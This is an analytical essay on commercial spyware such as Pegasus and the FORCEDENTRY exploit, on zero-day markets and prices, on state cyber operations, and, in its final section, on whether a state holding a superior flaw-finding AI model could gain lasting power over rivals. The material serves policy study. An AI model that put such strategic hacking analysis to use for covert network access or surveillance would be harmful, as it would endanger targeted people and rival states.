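In March 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined a Saudi activist's iPhone and found that NSO's Pegasus spyware had infected it. Months later the researchers re-examined a copy of the phone's data and found odd files that had arrived just before the infection. They sent the files to Apple on 7 September, and Apple released a patch six days later. In *FORCEDENTRY*, Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021) named the exploit and traced it to NSO through distinctive features of the spyware it installed, including a bug that left traces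 when Pegasus tried to erase its records.

FORCEDENTRY was a zero-click exploit, meaning it required no action from the phone's owner. In 2016, Pegasus had relied on text messages containing a link that a wary target could decline to tap. FORCEDENTRY arrived through Apple's iMessage and attacked the software that prepares images for display, so the attacker needed only a phone number or an Apple username. Beer and Groß considered it one of the most sophisticated exploits they had seen, comparable to work they had thought only a handful of states could do.

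FORCEDENTRY was at least NSO's third zero-click method in three years. In 2019 the company used a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature against more than 1,400 phones in two weeks, until WhatsApp fixed it. In 2020 it used an iMessage exploit that probably stopped working when Apple added a protective layer around incoming messages that September. Marczak and colleagues suspect that NSO built FORCEDENTRY to get around that layer, and believe it was in use by February 2021, about five months after Apple's change. A company that can replace a blocked exploit that quickly keeps its capability even when individual flaws are fixed.

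FORCEDENTRY was in known use for about seven months. RAND's mean lifespan of 6.9 years isn't directly comparable, because it counts from a flaw's discovery, and NSO may have held this one for some time before using it. But every use leaves evidence on the target's phone. Marczak and colleagues argue that spyware companies get exposed because governments use their products recklessly against activists and journalists, and watchdogs then find the spyware.

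Sharing an exploit chain among customers makes exposure more likely. As an invented example, suppose a chain costs $6 million and each customer independently has a 5% chance per year of exposing it. With one customer, the chain has a 95% chance of surviving the year. With 20 customers, that chance falls to 36%, but each customer's share of the cost falls to $300,000. Any holder that rents out its stockpile faces this trade-off between the cost per customer and how long a chain lasts.

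### Prices

Brokers buy flaws from the people who find them and resell them to the companies and governments that use them. Pesoli and colleagues record that in 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day, up to $5 million for Android, $3 million to $5 million for WhatsApp or iMessage, and up to $3.5 million for Apple's Safari browser. The highest offers on its 2019 list were $3 million, so the top price roughly doubled in five years. People in the industry attribute the rise to better protection, which makes each exploit more complicated and slower to build. Operation Zero, the Russian broker that bought Williams's stolen components, advertised up to $20 million for phone exploits in 2023.

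These are advertised maximums, and few sellers will have received them. Williams got at most $4 million for eight components, though he was selling parts and had no bargaining power.

Governments pay much less because they are renting access. In 2016 the New York Times published a price list from NSO's commercial proposals. NSO charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones. Customers could then add 10 more for $150,000, 50 for $500,000 or 100 for $800,000.

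| iPhones covered | Total price | Price per phone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.15 million | $115,000 |
| 20 | $1.30 million | $65,000 |
| 60 | $1.65 million | $27,500 |
| 110 | $1.95 million | about $17,700 |

Annual maintenance cost an additional 17% of the total. A government could monitor 110 people for less than half of Crowdfense's price for a single iPhone zero-day.

Two later disclosures involve similar sums. Thailand's narcotics police spent 247.5 million baht from the 2014 budget on Pegasus, about $7.6 million at the time, according to the news site The Thaiger (2026). The police told a court that their version required the target to tap a link, and that they stopped using it in October 2020 because they could not afford to renew the licence. Infokava's *Tusk says Poland's previous government wiretapped him with Pegasus* reports that Polish prosecutors have charged a former deputy justice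 minister over 25 million zlotys that went from a justice ministry fund towards Pegasus. Prosecutors say the government used the tool on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. The fund paid only part of the bill, so the average cost was at least 43,000 zlotys a person, or roughly $12,000.

A small state can afford to target a few hundred people with this spyware but not a whole population, so the spyware is a tool for watching party leaders, editors and organisers.

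### Google's count for 2025

Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025 before a patch was available, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. For the first time since it began tracking zero-days, it attributed more of them to commercial surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). Google could attribute only 42 of the 90. It firmly assigned 15 to vendors and 12 to states (Computer Weekly, *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*). Including probable cases raises the vendors' total to 18 (The Record, *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*).

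The vendors' lead of three is uncertain because 48 flaws have no known user. The count also favours the vendors, because several of the phone chains that researchers captured in 2025 used three or more flaws each. At three flaws per chain, the vendors' 15 zero-days would make only five chains. State groups linked to China, the most active espionage groups, concentrated on routers and security appliances, where a single flaw may be enough. Most of those devices can't run the monitoring software that detects intrusions, and Charrier and colleagues think their total of 14 zero-days in such devices is probably too low.

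Google's categories can also mislead because the vendors' customers are themselves governments, so the comparison is really between states that rent zero-days and states that find their own. The firmer conclusion is that renting has become one of the main ways states use zero-days.

### Journalists, opponents and investigators

NSO says it sells only to governments, to fight terrorism and serious crime, and a sale needs an Israeli export licence. Hulio, a co-founder who left in 2022, claims that its products saved hundreds of thousands of lives, but nobody outside the company can check that figure. Targets who were neither terrorists nor serious criminals have been easier to document.

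Mexico was among the first large customers for Pegasus, and in 2017 Citizen Lab reported attempts to infect the phones of the journalist Carmen Aristegui and of human rights lawyers there. In 2020 it found that Pegasus had infected 36 phones belonging to journalists, producers and executives at Al Jazeera. Four customers carried out those attacks, and Citizen Lab's *iMessage* page attributes one customer's attacks to Saudi Arabia and another's to the United Arab Emirates. Beer and Groß also name the New York Times reporter Ben Hubbard as a Saudi target.

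Other vendors' products have turned up in European democracies. In Greece, the targets of Predator, made by the Intellexa group, included the journalist Thanasis Koukakis and the opposition leader Nikos Androulakis. The head of Greek intelligence and the prime minister's chief aide resigned in August 2022, but the government denied buying Predator. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned about 90 people that someone had targeted them with Graphite, made by the Israeli company Paragon. Those warned included the Italian newspaper editor Francesco Cancellato and activists who rescue migrants at sea. An Italian parliamentary committee later concluded that the intelligence services had lawfully monitored the activists, but it found no evidence that they had spied on Cancellato.

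In July 2026 Citizen Lab announced that Pegasus had repeatedly infected the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek member of the European Parliament, in October 2022 and March 2023. At the time he sat on the Parliament's committee of inquiry into Pegasus, so the attackers may have been able to read its confidential papers. Citizen Lab didn't name a customer. This gap in the evidence is common, because forensic work can establish that spyware was on a phone, and often who made it, but not which customer sent it.

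Researchers confirmed at least 30 infections in Thailand between October 2020 and November 2021, mostly of people active in the pro-democracy protests. Nearly all of that period falls after the date the narcotics police say they stopped. Either that account is wrong or another customer was responsible, and the researchers found only circumstantial evidence of an operator inside the country. In November 2026, two Thai opposition leaders said that Apple had warned them of spyware attacks on their iPhones, while they were preparing a no-confidence debate. Neither has confirmed an infection.

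The most recent confirmed cases are in Serbia. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that Pegasus infected a student activist's iPhone in December 2025 and January 2026, during what the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, calls the country's biggest wave of spyware so far. Citizen Lab believes Apple had already patched the exploit by April 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone*. If so, the phone was probably running software at least eight months old, and the Pegasus customer didn't need a zero-day to get in.

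### What the spying gained

Vladan Djokic, the rector of the University of Belgrade, had publicly supported the student protesters. In October 2026, days before a parliamentary election, Citizen Lab reported that Pegasus spyware had infected his phone. The same day, a pro-government tabloid published what it presented as audio of Djokic discussing his political ambitions, according to The Times of Israel's *Serbian opposition figure targeted with Israeli-made spyware, research group says*. The tabloid didn't explain where the audio came from. The timing suggests that it may have come from his phone, but nobody has proved this.

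The evidence from Poland's 2019 election is stronger because the stolen messages can be traced further. Pegasus was on the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the main opposition party's campaign. According to the Associated Press, state television broadcast doctored versions of messages stolen from that phone. The ruling Law and Justice party then won 235 of 460 seats, four more than it needed for a majority.

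With such a small margin, even a minor effect on voters could have mattered. But Law and Justice finished about 16 percentage points ahead of its nearest rival, and no study has separated the effect of the messages from the rest of the campaign. The private benefit is even harder to judge, because a government that reads its opponents' plans can prepare for them, and the opponents may never learn why their plans failed.

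The party lost power after the 2023 election despite this advantage. By December 2026 nine people were suspects in the Pegasus cases, including former heads of the anti-corruption bureau and the police. The party denies wrongdoing, and one of its politicians, Michał Woś, says courts authorised every use of the spyware. In Greece, the governing party won re-election in 2023, less than a year after the resignations. Two countries are too few to show how much a scandal harms a government, but they give a buyer some reason to expect that it will survive one.

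The harm to individuals may be easier to establish than the political effect, though its causes can also be uncertain. In 2018 Citizen Lab concluded that a Saudi-linked NSO customer had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident in Canada who exchanged messages with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Saudi agents murdered Khashoggi that October. Abdulaziz believes the intercepted messages contributed to the killing, but NSO denies that its technology was involved.

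### Blacklists, lawsuits and new owners

In November 2021 the United States put NSO Group on its Entity List, which severely restricts American companies from doing business with a listed firm. Mint's *WhatsApp accuses Israeli spyware NSO Group's Pegasus of targeting users again* reported in June 2026 that the company's attempts to reverse the listing had failed. The industry has continued to operate. Spyware from Candiru, another listed Israeli company, reached devices at NATO, the United Nations, the EU and Al Jazeera in 2024 and 2025 through online advertisements that infected them without a click, according to Financiarul's *Citizen Lab spune că reclame infectau fără clic dispozitive de la NATO*. In December 2025 Google warned that several hundred accounts had been targeted with Predator, although its vendor, Intellexa, was under American sanctions. Business and Human Rights Resource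 Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator* (2025) quotes Google's complaint that the vendors "continue to operate unimpeded".

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over the attack on its users and won. In May 2025 a jury awarded Meta, which owns WhatsApp, about $167 million. The judge, Phyllis Hamilton, cut that to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp and its users, which NSO said could put it out of business. NSO is appealing against the order (Singh, 2026, *Meta declares war on Israeli spyware firm*).

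In June 2026 Meta asked the court to hold NSO in contempt, saying NSO was behind malicious links sent to fewer than ten WhatsApp users, most of them in Jordan and Lebanon. Judge Hamilton refused on 16 October. She found that WhatsApp had not provided "clear and convincing evidence"; it had offered the testimony of one engineer, who linked 23 new accounts to NSO but gave few details of how he had done so (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). *NSO Avoids Contempt As WhatsApp Says It's Still Hacking* (Dreid, 2026) explains that the original order was also imprecise, because it restricted NSO from creating new accounts but didn't clearly forbid it to use the ones it already had.

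WhatsApp withheld the details because publishing its detection methods would help spyware companies evade them. Apple had dropped its suit against NSO in September 2024 for much the same reason. Courts need evidence that security teams can't safely reveal, so lawsuits will probably remain a weak check on current spyware attacks, even when they succeed against an old one.

Apple's warnings to users may do more, because they require no proof in court, the vendor can't appeal them, and they prompt people to have their phones examined. The Serbian student's case began with one of at least 14 such warnings that the SHARE Foundation documented. In the timing model's terms, each warning lowers an exploit's stealth.

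American policy has been less consistent than the Entity List suggests. In March 2023 President Biden forbade federal agencies to use commercial spyware that endangered American security or that foreign governments had used for repression. Agencies could still buy from vendors with better reputations, and in September 2024 the immigration agency ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon. The government suspended the contract for review within weeks and revived it in August 2025, seven months after WhatsApp's warnings about Graphite, Paragon's spyware. American investors had bought Paragon by then, and in October 2025 another American group took control of NSO. NSO was still on the Entity List in June 2026, but a government has more reason to protect spyware companies when its citizens own them and its agencies use their products.

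### One stockpile with many users

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, counted at least 74 governments that bought spyware or phone-forensics tools from commercial firms between 2011 and 2023. Forty-four were autocracies. Fewer than 74 bought spyware, because the count includes governments that bought only forensics tools, which usually work only on a phone the police already have.

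The trade is an unusual case of proliferation among rivals because it gives these governments the use of zero-days, while the ability to find them stays with a few companies and their suppliers. Any state with a few million dollars can spy on a foreign minister's phone, so the access gives no buyer much of an edge over other states. But a buyer can gain real power over opponents at home, such as a student movement, because they can't buy Pegasus. That power doesn't depend on how many other governments have the same tool.

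Spyware also requires very little general adoption. In Poland, a country of about 38 million people, one bureau and 578 targets were enough to reach an opposition party's campaign chief. The targets already carried phones, much as Natanz already had Windows computers.

Buying this access makes a government somewhat dependent on its supplier. *NSO Group had ‘full access’ to data collected through spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, asserted that NSO had "full access" to what the previous government collected, which contradicts the company's long-standing claim that it can't see its customers' data. Tusk leads the side that was spied on, and prosecutors have been more cautious. They said in October that the data had left Poland and that NSO could technically read it, but investigators have not publicly established that it did, according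 to Antena 3's *Donald Tusk spune că israelienii din spatele programului spion „Pegasus” au avut* (2026). A former deputy justice minister called the claim fake. Even if NSO never looked, a government that relies on a foreign company's spyware has to trust that company, and the state that licenses it, with its most sensitive operations.

### What AI does to the vendors

Spyware vendors mostly sell access to phones and browsers, where flaws should lose their value fastest. At RAND's loss rate, a chain of three flaws has a 65% chance of surviving a year. If that rate rose in line with the growth in disclosures that Mosk measured, the chance would fall to 39%, and the average chain would last about a year instead of 2.3 years. A vendor would have to find replacements more than twice as often to maintain its customers' access. If flaws run short, as Green expects, the shortage would hurt these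 companies before it hurt an agency such as the NSA, which has other ways into a network.

Vendors may lose flaws like the one behind FORCEDENTRY. The faulty code came from an open-source program, and the mistake, a number too large for the space reserved for it, was of the same kind as one that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD. Building the exploit was the exceptional part, but AI may make that cheaper for vendors too. Google's review forecast that in 2026 attackers would use AI to find flaws and build exploits faster, while defenders would use it to find and patch flaws first.

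AI could push exploit prices up or down. Pesoli and colleagues treat an exploit's price as depending on its usefulness to the buyer, scarcity, exclusivity, legal risk and available substitutes, with production cost only limiting supply. Prices would fall if spyware vendors benefited most from cheaper discovery, and rise if Apple and Google benefited most and patched flaws faster. A vendor with fewer zero-days could also exploit patched flaws on phones that haven't been updated, as the customer in the Serbian student's case seems to have done. Officials who update promptly would then be much safer than students with old phones.

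Hulio's new company, Dream, sells governments cybersecurity tools, including some that find vulnerabilities, and AI models that run on a government's own computers. The company was worth $3 billion in June 2026, and Hulio says two governments have installed the models. Dream offers the models for tasks such as analysing classified information and improving procurement, not for hacking. But a government that ran a sufficiently capable model on its own computers could find and maintain its own exploits, and would no longer have to let a supplier control the infection server.

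## What states have gained from cyber operations in peace and war

States are harder targets than the journalists and politicians whom governments spied on with Pegasus, because a state can search its networks for intruders, retaliate or refuse to change its policy. States have hacked one another to steal secrets, disrupt an enemy in wartime and extract concessions, with widely varying success.

### Stealing secrets

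In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, hid a back door in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update. The SVR explored only a small share of their networks further, which helped it stay hidden for about nine months. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among the victims. The hackers read emails at the Treasury, Commerce and Justice departments, but officials reported no evidence that they had reached classified networks.

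Customers installed the SVR's malicious code themselves as part of a genuine, signed Orion update, so the SVR did not need a flaw in Orion. It entered some other networks by guessing passwords, and it forged the digital tokens that prove a user's identity. SolarWinds never established how the SVR first got into its systems, though it considered a zero-day in another company's software as one possibility. Even if the SVR did use a zero-day there, it did not need a new one for each agency it spied on.

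In late 2024 American officials disclosed that a Chinese state hacking group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine US telecommunications companies. The group collected records of who called whom for more than a million people, many of them around Washington. It also intercepted the calls or texts of a much smaller number, including people connected to both presidential campaigns. It reached systems that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, which could help China learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. In August 2025 the NSA, the FBI, CISA and allied agencies reported that the hackers had succeeded by using publicly known flaws, and that investigators had not seen them use a zero-day. Cisco had patched one of those flaws in 2018.

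Both services gained something valuable with few or no zero-days, but it is harder to say what they did with it. The clearest political consequence of an earlier theft by China went against China. As Valeriano and Maness (2018) recount in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, Chinese hackers stole the personal records of more than 20 million American federal employees and contractors. After the theft was discovered in 2015, President Obama and President Xi agreed to stop stealing each other's intellectual property. China kept the records but reportedly cut its hacking of American targets sharply for a time.

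### Russia's operations in Ukraine

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, many Western observers expected all-out cyberattacks. The Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025) recalls that CISA worried about a repeat of NotPetya, which had spread from Ukraine to companies around the world.

An hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian military intelligence disabled modems on a satellite network that the American company Viasat ran and Ukraine's armed forces used. Viasat said the attackers got in through a badly configured remote-access device rather than a zero-day. Customers in several other European countries also lost their connections.

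Specialists still disagree about how much the attack helped Russia. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first described "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". He later agreed with a spokeswoman that there was no information that the attack had worsened communications within the armed forces. In *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Bateman (2022) considers it plausible but unconfirmed that the attack hampered Ukrainian front-line units. He notes that ordinary radio jamming gave Russian forces an advantage in the battle for Kyiv.

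Bateman separates operations that disrupt or destroy systems, which he calls cyber "fires", from those that collect intelligence. Russia began the war with a large wave of attacks that erased data, but these reportedly caused only limited disruption. Within weeks the attacks had become much rarer, weaker and less inventive. Most of them hit the same kinds of target as Russian missiles and shells, such as power and transport, and the physical weapons seem to have done hundreds or thousands of times more damage. Russia also gained little from the potential advantages of hacking, such as deniability or reversible effects, since it was already bombing cities openly.

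Russia probably hacked mainly to gather intelligence during the war, but this too seems to have helped its army little. Russian gunners found their targets mostly with drones. Bateman doubts that Russian commanders based their main decisions on careful intelligence of any kind, so they might not have used what better hacking would have found.

His study covers only the first ten months of the war, and it depends on governments and companies that had reasons to slant their accounts. Ukraine wanted to look resilient, and the technology firms defending it wanted credit. Some Western officials thought outsiders had underrated the Russian effort. David Cattler and Daniel Black, two NATO intelligence officials, called cyber operations Russia's biggest military success up to April 2022. But they also wrote that no single domain decides a war, which is close to what the sceptics believe. Much of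 the disagreement comes from different standards of success. Specialists still disagreed more than a year and a half into the war, according to CNA (2023), an American research organisation.

Evidence from before and after Bateman's period supports the same conclusion. *Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2017) compared cyberattacks with battlefield events during the earlier fighting in eastern Ukraine. Its data covered 1,841 cyber events, by Valeriano and Maness's count. The cyberattacks had no discernible effect on the fighting, while conventional attacks regularly drew reprisals. In December 2023, in one of the most damaging cyberattacks of the war, Russian hackers wiped thousands of machines at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off about 24 million customers for days. Ukraine's security service said the effect on the armed forces was small because they relied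 on other systems, and the attack did not visibly move the front.

### American operations in Caracas and Iran

The United States has used hacking differently, as a brief aid to forces that were already far stronger than their opponents. In June 2025 General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed Cyber Command among the forces that had supported the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, but he did not describe its part.

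In 2026 American officials began to speak more openly about cyber operations. On 3 January US forces seized the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro, during a power cut in Caracas. President Trump attributed the power cut to "a certain expertise that we have", and Lawfare calls this public claim of credit unprecedented. Caine said that Cyber Command and Space Command had helped prepare for the raid. A Cyber Command spokesperson told Axios only that the command was "proud to support" it.

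Unnamed officials told the New York Times that hackers had cut the power and disrupted air-defence radar, and had restored most of the electricity within minutes. Some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was staying had no power for up to three days, according to SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated*. Physical attack is a likely reason for the longer outages. Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* reports that pictures from the city showed heavy damage to at least three substations, which experts thought could explain the blackout by itself. Venezuela's grid also often fails on its own, according to RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*. The evidence is consistent with hackers causing a short outage and explosives causing a longer one, but nobody outside the operation can yet tell how much of the blackout each caused.

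Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, began at the end of February with strikes that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Caine called Cyber Command and Space Command the "first movers". According to The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*, he claimed that they had disrupted communications and sensor networks and left Iran unable to see or respond effectively. He had every reason to praise the operation, and because he described the two commands together, his account does not show which effects came from hacking and which from satellite jamming. Former officials told Breaking Defense (2026) that they expected the cyber effort to shift towards collecting intelligence as the campaign went on.

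That expectation fits Bateman's main lesson from Ukraine, that cyberattacks work best in a surprise opening and matter less as a war gets longer. Neither American operation relied on hacking alone. American forces still had to fly into Caracas and find Maduro. No official has disclosed whether either operation used a zero-day.

### How often cyber operations win concessions

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and Benjamin Jensen have spent years counting how often states use hacking to coerce another government into doing something it would rather not do. They record their counts in the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset.

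The researchers record an incident only if the two countries are established rivals and a government started or approved the operation. The target must be a government body or something important to national security, such as a power grid, a defence contractor or a major news organisation. At least two verifiable sources must support the attribution, and the researchers wait at least a year before recording an incident because early accusations often change. They count each operation with a particular aim as one incident, even if it infects thousands of computers, so Stuxnet counts once.

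| Version | Period | Incidents | Share that won a concession | Number this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2000–2014 | 192 | 5% | about 10 |
| 1.5 | 2000–2016 | 266 | 4.5% | about 12 |
| 2.0 | 2000–2020 | 433 | 2.8% | about 12 |

The figures for the last two versions come from the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. The share fell because the researchers added 167 incidents while the total number of concessions stayed the same. They continue to make small revisions, and *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) gives 429 incidents for the newest version.

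Other forms of pressure also contributed to the dozen successes. In a Cato Institute paper that used an unfinished version of the data, Valeriano and Jensen found 11 concessions, all temporary, in 272 operations. In every case the attacker had also used diplomacy, sanctions or military threats. Most of the 11 came from long American campaigns against foreign spies, usually Chinese or Russian.

The rate is low partly because of what the operations were for. Espionage makes up 61% of the incidents in version 2.0, and spies who want to stay hidden don't demand concessions. In the data that Valeriano and Jensen used, about 40 operations tried to damage or destroy something. Even if all 11 concessions came from those 40, their success rate would be about 28%, compared with 4% overall. The dataset also leaves out threats that succeeded without an attack. Such cases would be hard to find, but they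 are the outcome a coercer would most want.

Valeriano and Jensen also found that only 89 of the 272 operations, about a third, drew a cyber response within a year, and most responses were mild. A holder that uses a flaw might therefore expect little cyber retaliation, at least for attacks as mild as those in the data. No incident up to 2020 scored above six on the dataset's ten-point severity scale, where ten means mass deaths.

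### Why secrecy weakens a threat

An army can parade a new missile and still fire it later. War on the Rocks contrasts this with hacking, where planning a particular attack requires secrecy. Suppose the agency with the Larkview exploit tells the port authority's government to change its policy or lose the port. Officials have little reason to believe the threat unless the agency explains how it would carry it out, and if it does, they will remove Larkview by evening.

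*The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), by Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, argues that a coercer has to communicate its threat clearly, make complying better for the target than resisting, convince the target that it will carry out the threat, and reassure the target that the harm will stop if it complies. Secrecy interferes with most of these. A government that hides its part in an attack can't easily attach a demand to it. If it has a back door in a port's computers, the port's officials have no good way to check that it has given up its access.

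Borghard and Lonergan add in a later paper, *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, that a state may not have a usable cyber capability when it wants to hit back, and can't be sure what effect one would have. Both problems would be smaller with a threat to bomb the port.

Ransomware gangs avoid the secrecy problem by locking the victim's files before making any demand, so they don't need to prove that they can carry out a threat. They then sell the victim the key. The method works best when the victim can pay quietly and the price is lower than the loss. A government that publicly gives in to a foreign state loses much more, because it damages its reputation at home and makes further demands more likely.

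### Gains that add up below the level of war

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) that states in cyberspace mostly take what they want without asking, so counting concessions measures the wrong thing. A country that steals a fighter jet design, for example, does not need the owner to concede anything. In their National Interest article *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, they write that Russia, China, North Korea and Iran have done this for years, seizing one opportunity after another "for cumulative gain while eroding U.S. power".

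On this view, the absence of spectacular attacks doesn't show that hacking is unimportant. An Institute for Defense Analyses paper argues that threats of retaliation seem to deter cyberattacks as harmful as an armed attack, but not the steady activity below that level. *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes*, by Harknett and Smeets, argues that the literature has focused too much on destruction, and uses Chinese operations to show how smaller operations might affect the sources of a country's power.

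The theory's supporters are influential and have a stake in it. Goldman worked as a strategist at Cyber Command, which adopted "persistent engagement" as its approach in 2018. A reviewer in War on the Rocks thought the early war in Ukraine was consistent with the theory, which predicts that outright cyber warfare will be rare. But sceptics such as Valeriano predict the same, so the war provides little evidence for one view over the other.

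The main disagreement is over whether the gains accumulate. A stolen negotiating position loses its value once the talks end, but the personnel records from 2015 could help a foreign intelligence service identify American officials for decades. Valeriano and Maness give China's theft of plans for the F-35 fighter as an example of long-term espionage. Plans save research, but building the aircraft also takes factories and engineers who know things the plans leave out, as the centrifuge engineers did in the Stuxnet case. Each side also steals from the other, so only the difference between their gains changes the balance of power. Settling the question would require an estimate of how strong China would be today without the stolen material, and there is no convincing one.

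The best available argument for a stockpile's peacetime value is still that its holder could use the flaws for theft. This would require no threats, publicity or agreement from the victim, and the holder's advantage would grow as long as it kept collecting more than its rivals.

### Access kept for a future war

Volt Typhoon, another Chinese state group, seems to have stolen very little. Microsoft and Western governments exposed it in May 2023. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI assessed that it had entered American communications, energy, transport and water networks so that China could disrupt them in a major crisis or conflict. It had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies reported that it often used published exploits for known flaws, though it could also find and use zero-days. Once inside, it relied on stolen passwords and the networks' own administrative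 tools, which made it hard to detect.

In a war over Taiwan, the access might slow the movement of American troops and supplies or frighten the public. Keeping access also avoids some of the problems with threatening to use a flaw. When the Americans publicised the group, they helped many operators remove it, but they could not be sure they had found every network it had entered. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a private meeting in December 2024. If the Americans present understood them correctly, China was using uncertainty about the remaining access as a warning. There is no public evidence that the warning changed American policy.

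Its wartime value is equally unproven. Bateman observes that China's cyber forces are probably larger than Russia's but have carried out far fewer disruptive attacks, so they might open a war more effectively or bungle the opening through inexperience. The war in Ukraine also suggests that an attacker's best chance comes at the start. Five years of work might produce a few days of confusion, which could still matter a great deal if an invasion depended on those days.

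### What cheaper discovery might change

Hacking has given states intelligence, most clearly in peacetime, and has probably helped strong armed forces at the start of an attack. It has rarely made another government make concessions. Because so many of the successful operations used known flaws or stolen passwords, more zero-days would probably not have changed most of these outcomes.

That history comes from a period when good exploits were scarce and states rationed them. The 433 incidents in the dataset average about 21 a year among all the world's rival states. No government has broken into thousands of important systems in one week and kept its access, so there is no past case for estimating the effects. The record also omits undetected operations.

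A very large stockpile might make coercion easier. An agency that knows only one flaw in a port's systems loses its threat by demonstrating it, because the target can then patch the flaw. An agency with forty could shut the port for an hour, let the target government patch the flaw it used, and do it again the next day with another. After two or three demonstrations, the government might believe that more would follow. This would work only if the patches and the investigation left most of the other flaws usable, and if the target could not retaliate by other means.

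In wartime, attackers are limited by how fast they can replace what they use. Bateman estimates that a war of that size requires a pace that Russia could sustain for weeks at most. He suggests that armed forces may have to attack in short waves and rebuild between them. AI could shorten the rebuilding and let each wave use fewer trained operators. But Bateman also attributes Russia's poor results to many other causes, including Ukraine's defences and the way Russian generals made decisions. He thinks reversing several of them might still not have made Russia's cyber operations much more useful.

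## Whether one holder of a superior AI could gain lasting power

When exploits were scarce, the stockpile itself was valuable because experts could take months to replace a lost flaw. If an AI system finds new flaws as fast as others repair the old ones, its holder can replace any flaw it loses and needs to keep only the model to itself. The holder's advantage lasts until a rival builds or steals an equally good model.

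### Stock against discovery capacity

The earlier formula for a shrinking stockpile can include the length of the lead. Suppose the holder's model finds a usable flaws a year, and outsiders expose them at a yearly rate h. Suppose also that a rival gets an equal model L years later and can then find whatever the holder found. Each flaw stops being exclusive when an outsider exposes it or when it is L years old, whichever comes first, so

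flaws held exclusively = a × (1 − e^(−hL)) ÷ h

The table's value for a, 1,200 per year, and its three-month life are both invented. The three-month life is for the case where software makers search their code with a model as good as the holder's.

| Average life of a flaw | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years (RAND's estimate) | 580 | 1,120 |
| 3 months | 260 | 290 |

Doubling the holder's lead nearly doubles its exclusive stock if software makers have no comparable tool, but if they have one, another six months adds about 30 flaws. A holder therefore gains most by keeping the model from the other side's defenders as well as its attackers. Anthropic's ban on companies under Chinese control already creates such an imbalance, as Mosk found. But a patch for Windows or Linux also reaches users in China, so an American holder can't easily protect its own country's software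 without also fixing some flaws it could exploit in China.

### The case for a decisive advantage

In 2025, a year before Mythos Preview, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND listed "wonder weapons" among the security problems that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) might cause. One of their examples was a system so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that its owner could launch a first cyber strike that disabled the enemy's ability to retaliate in kind.

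*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that AI far beyond human ability could speed up the invention of every kind of weapon. It also warns that a developer could use AI to improve AI, which would turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close.

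The former officials Ben Buchanan and Michael Sulmeyer discussed a model that already existed in their conversation with Schneider. Sulmeyer described hacking as a race between the attacker who knows of a flaw and the defenders who must find it, fix it and distribute the fix. If only the attacker has the tool and the defenders don't know, he said, "it's pretty open season". Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, added that AI could now help at every step of an operation as well as with finding flaws.

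None of these writers sets out the whole argument, but together their points describe how a state could gain lasting power without AI being widely adopted. The state gets a model that finds software flaws nobody else can find. It uses the model to search the software that a rival's government, armed forces and industries run, and finds ways into most of it. The rival can't repair flaws it doesn't know about, so the holder enters many networks quietly and quickly. The holder then either attacks or stays hidden, reading the rival's plans and slowing its AI work. By the time the rival has an equal model, the holder is too far ahead to catch.

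The proponents disagree about what the access is for. RAND's example is a single disabling attack. Buchanan would expect a state to use such a model for intelligence and for gaining a foothold in networks it might need later, to avoid revealing flaws that nobody else knew about. He has long thought that the real advantage of hacking is "the slow, insidious shaping of the environment", with blackouts an occasional extra. His version is much easier to believe, since states have done this for decades, but it would give the state less power. A government that reads its rival's communications for years may bargain better without ever being able to dictate terms.

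Mitre and Predd are cautious about their own example. They write that technological breakthroughs have rarely produced weapons with an immediate, decisive effect (nuclear weapons are the exception), and that an institution's culture and procedures usually determine how much it gains from them. Horowitz made much the same point about warships and suicide bombing.
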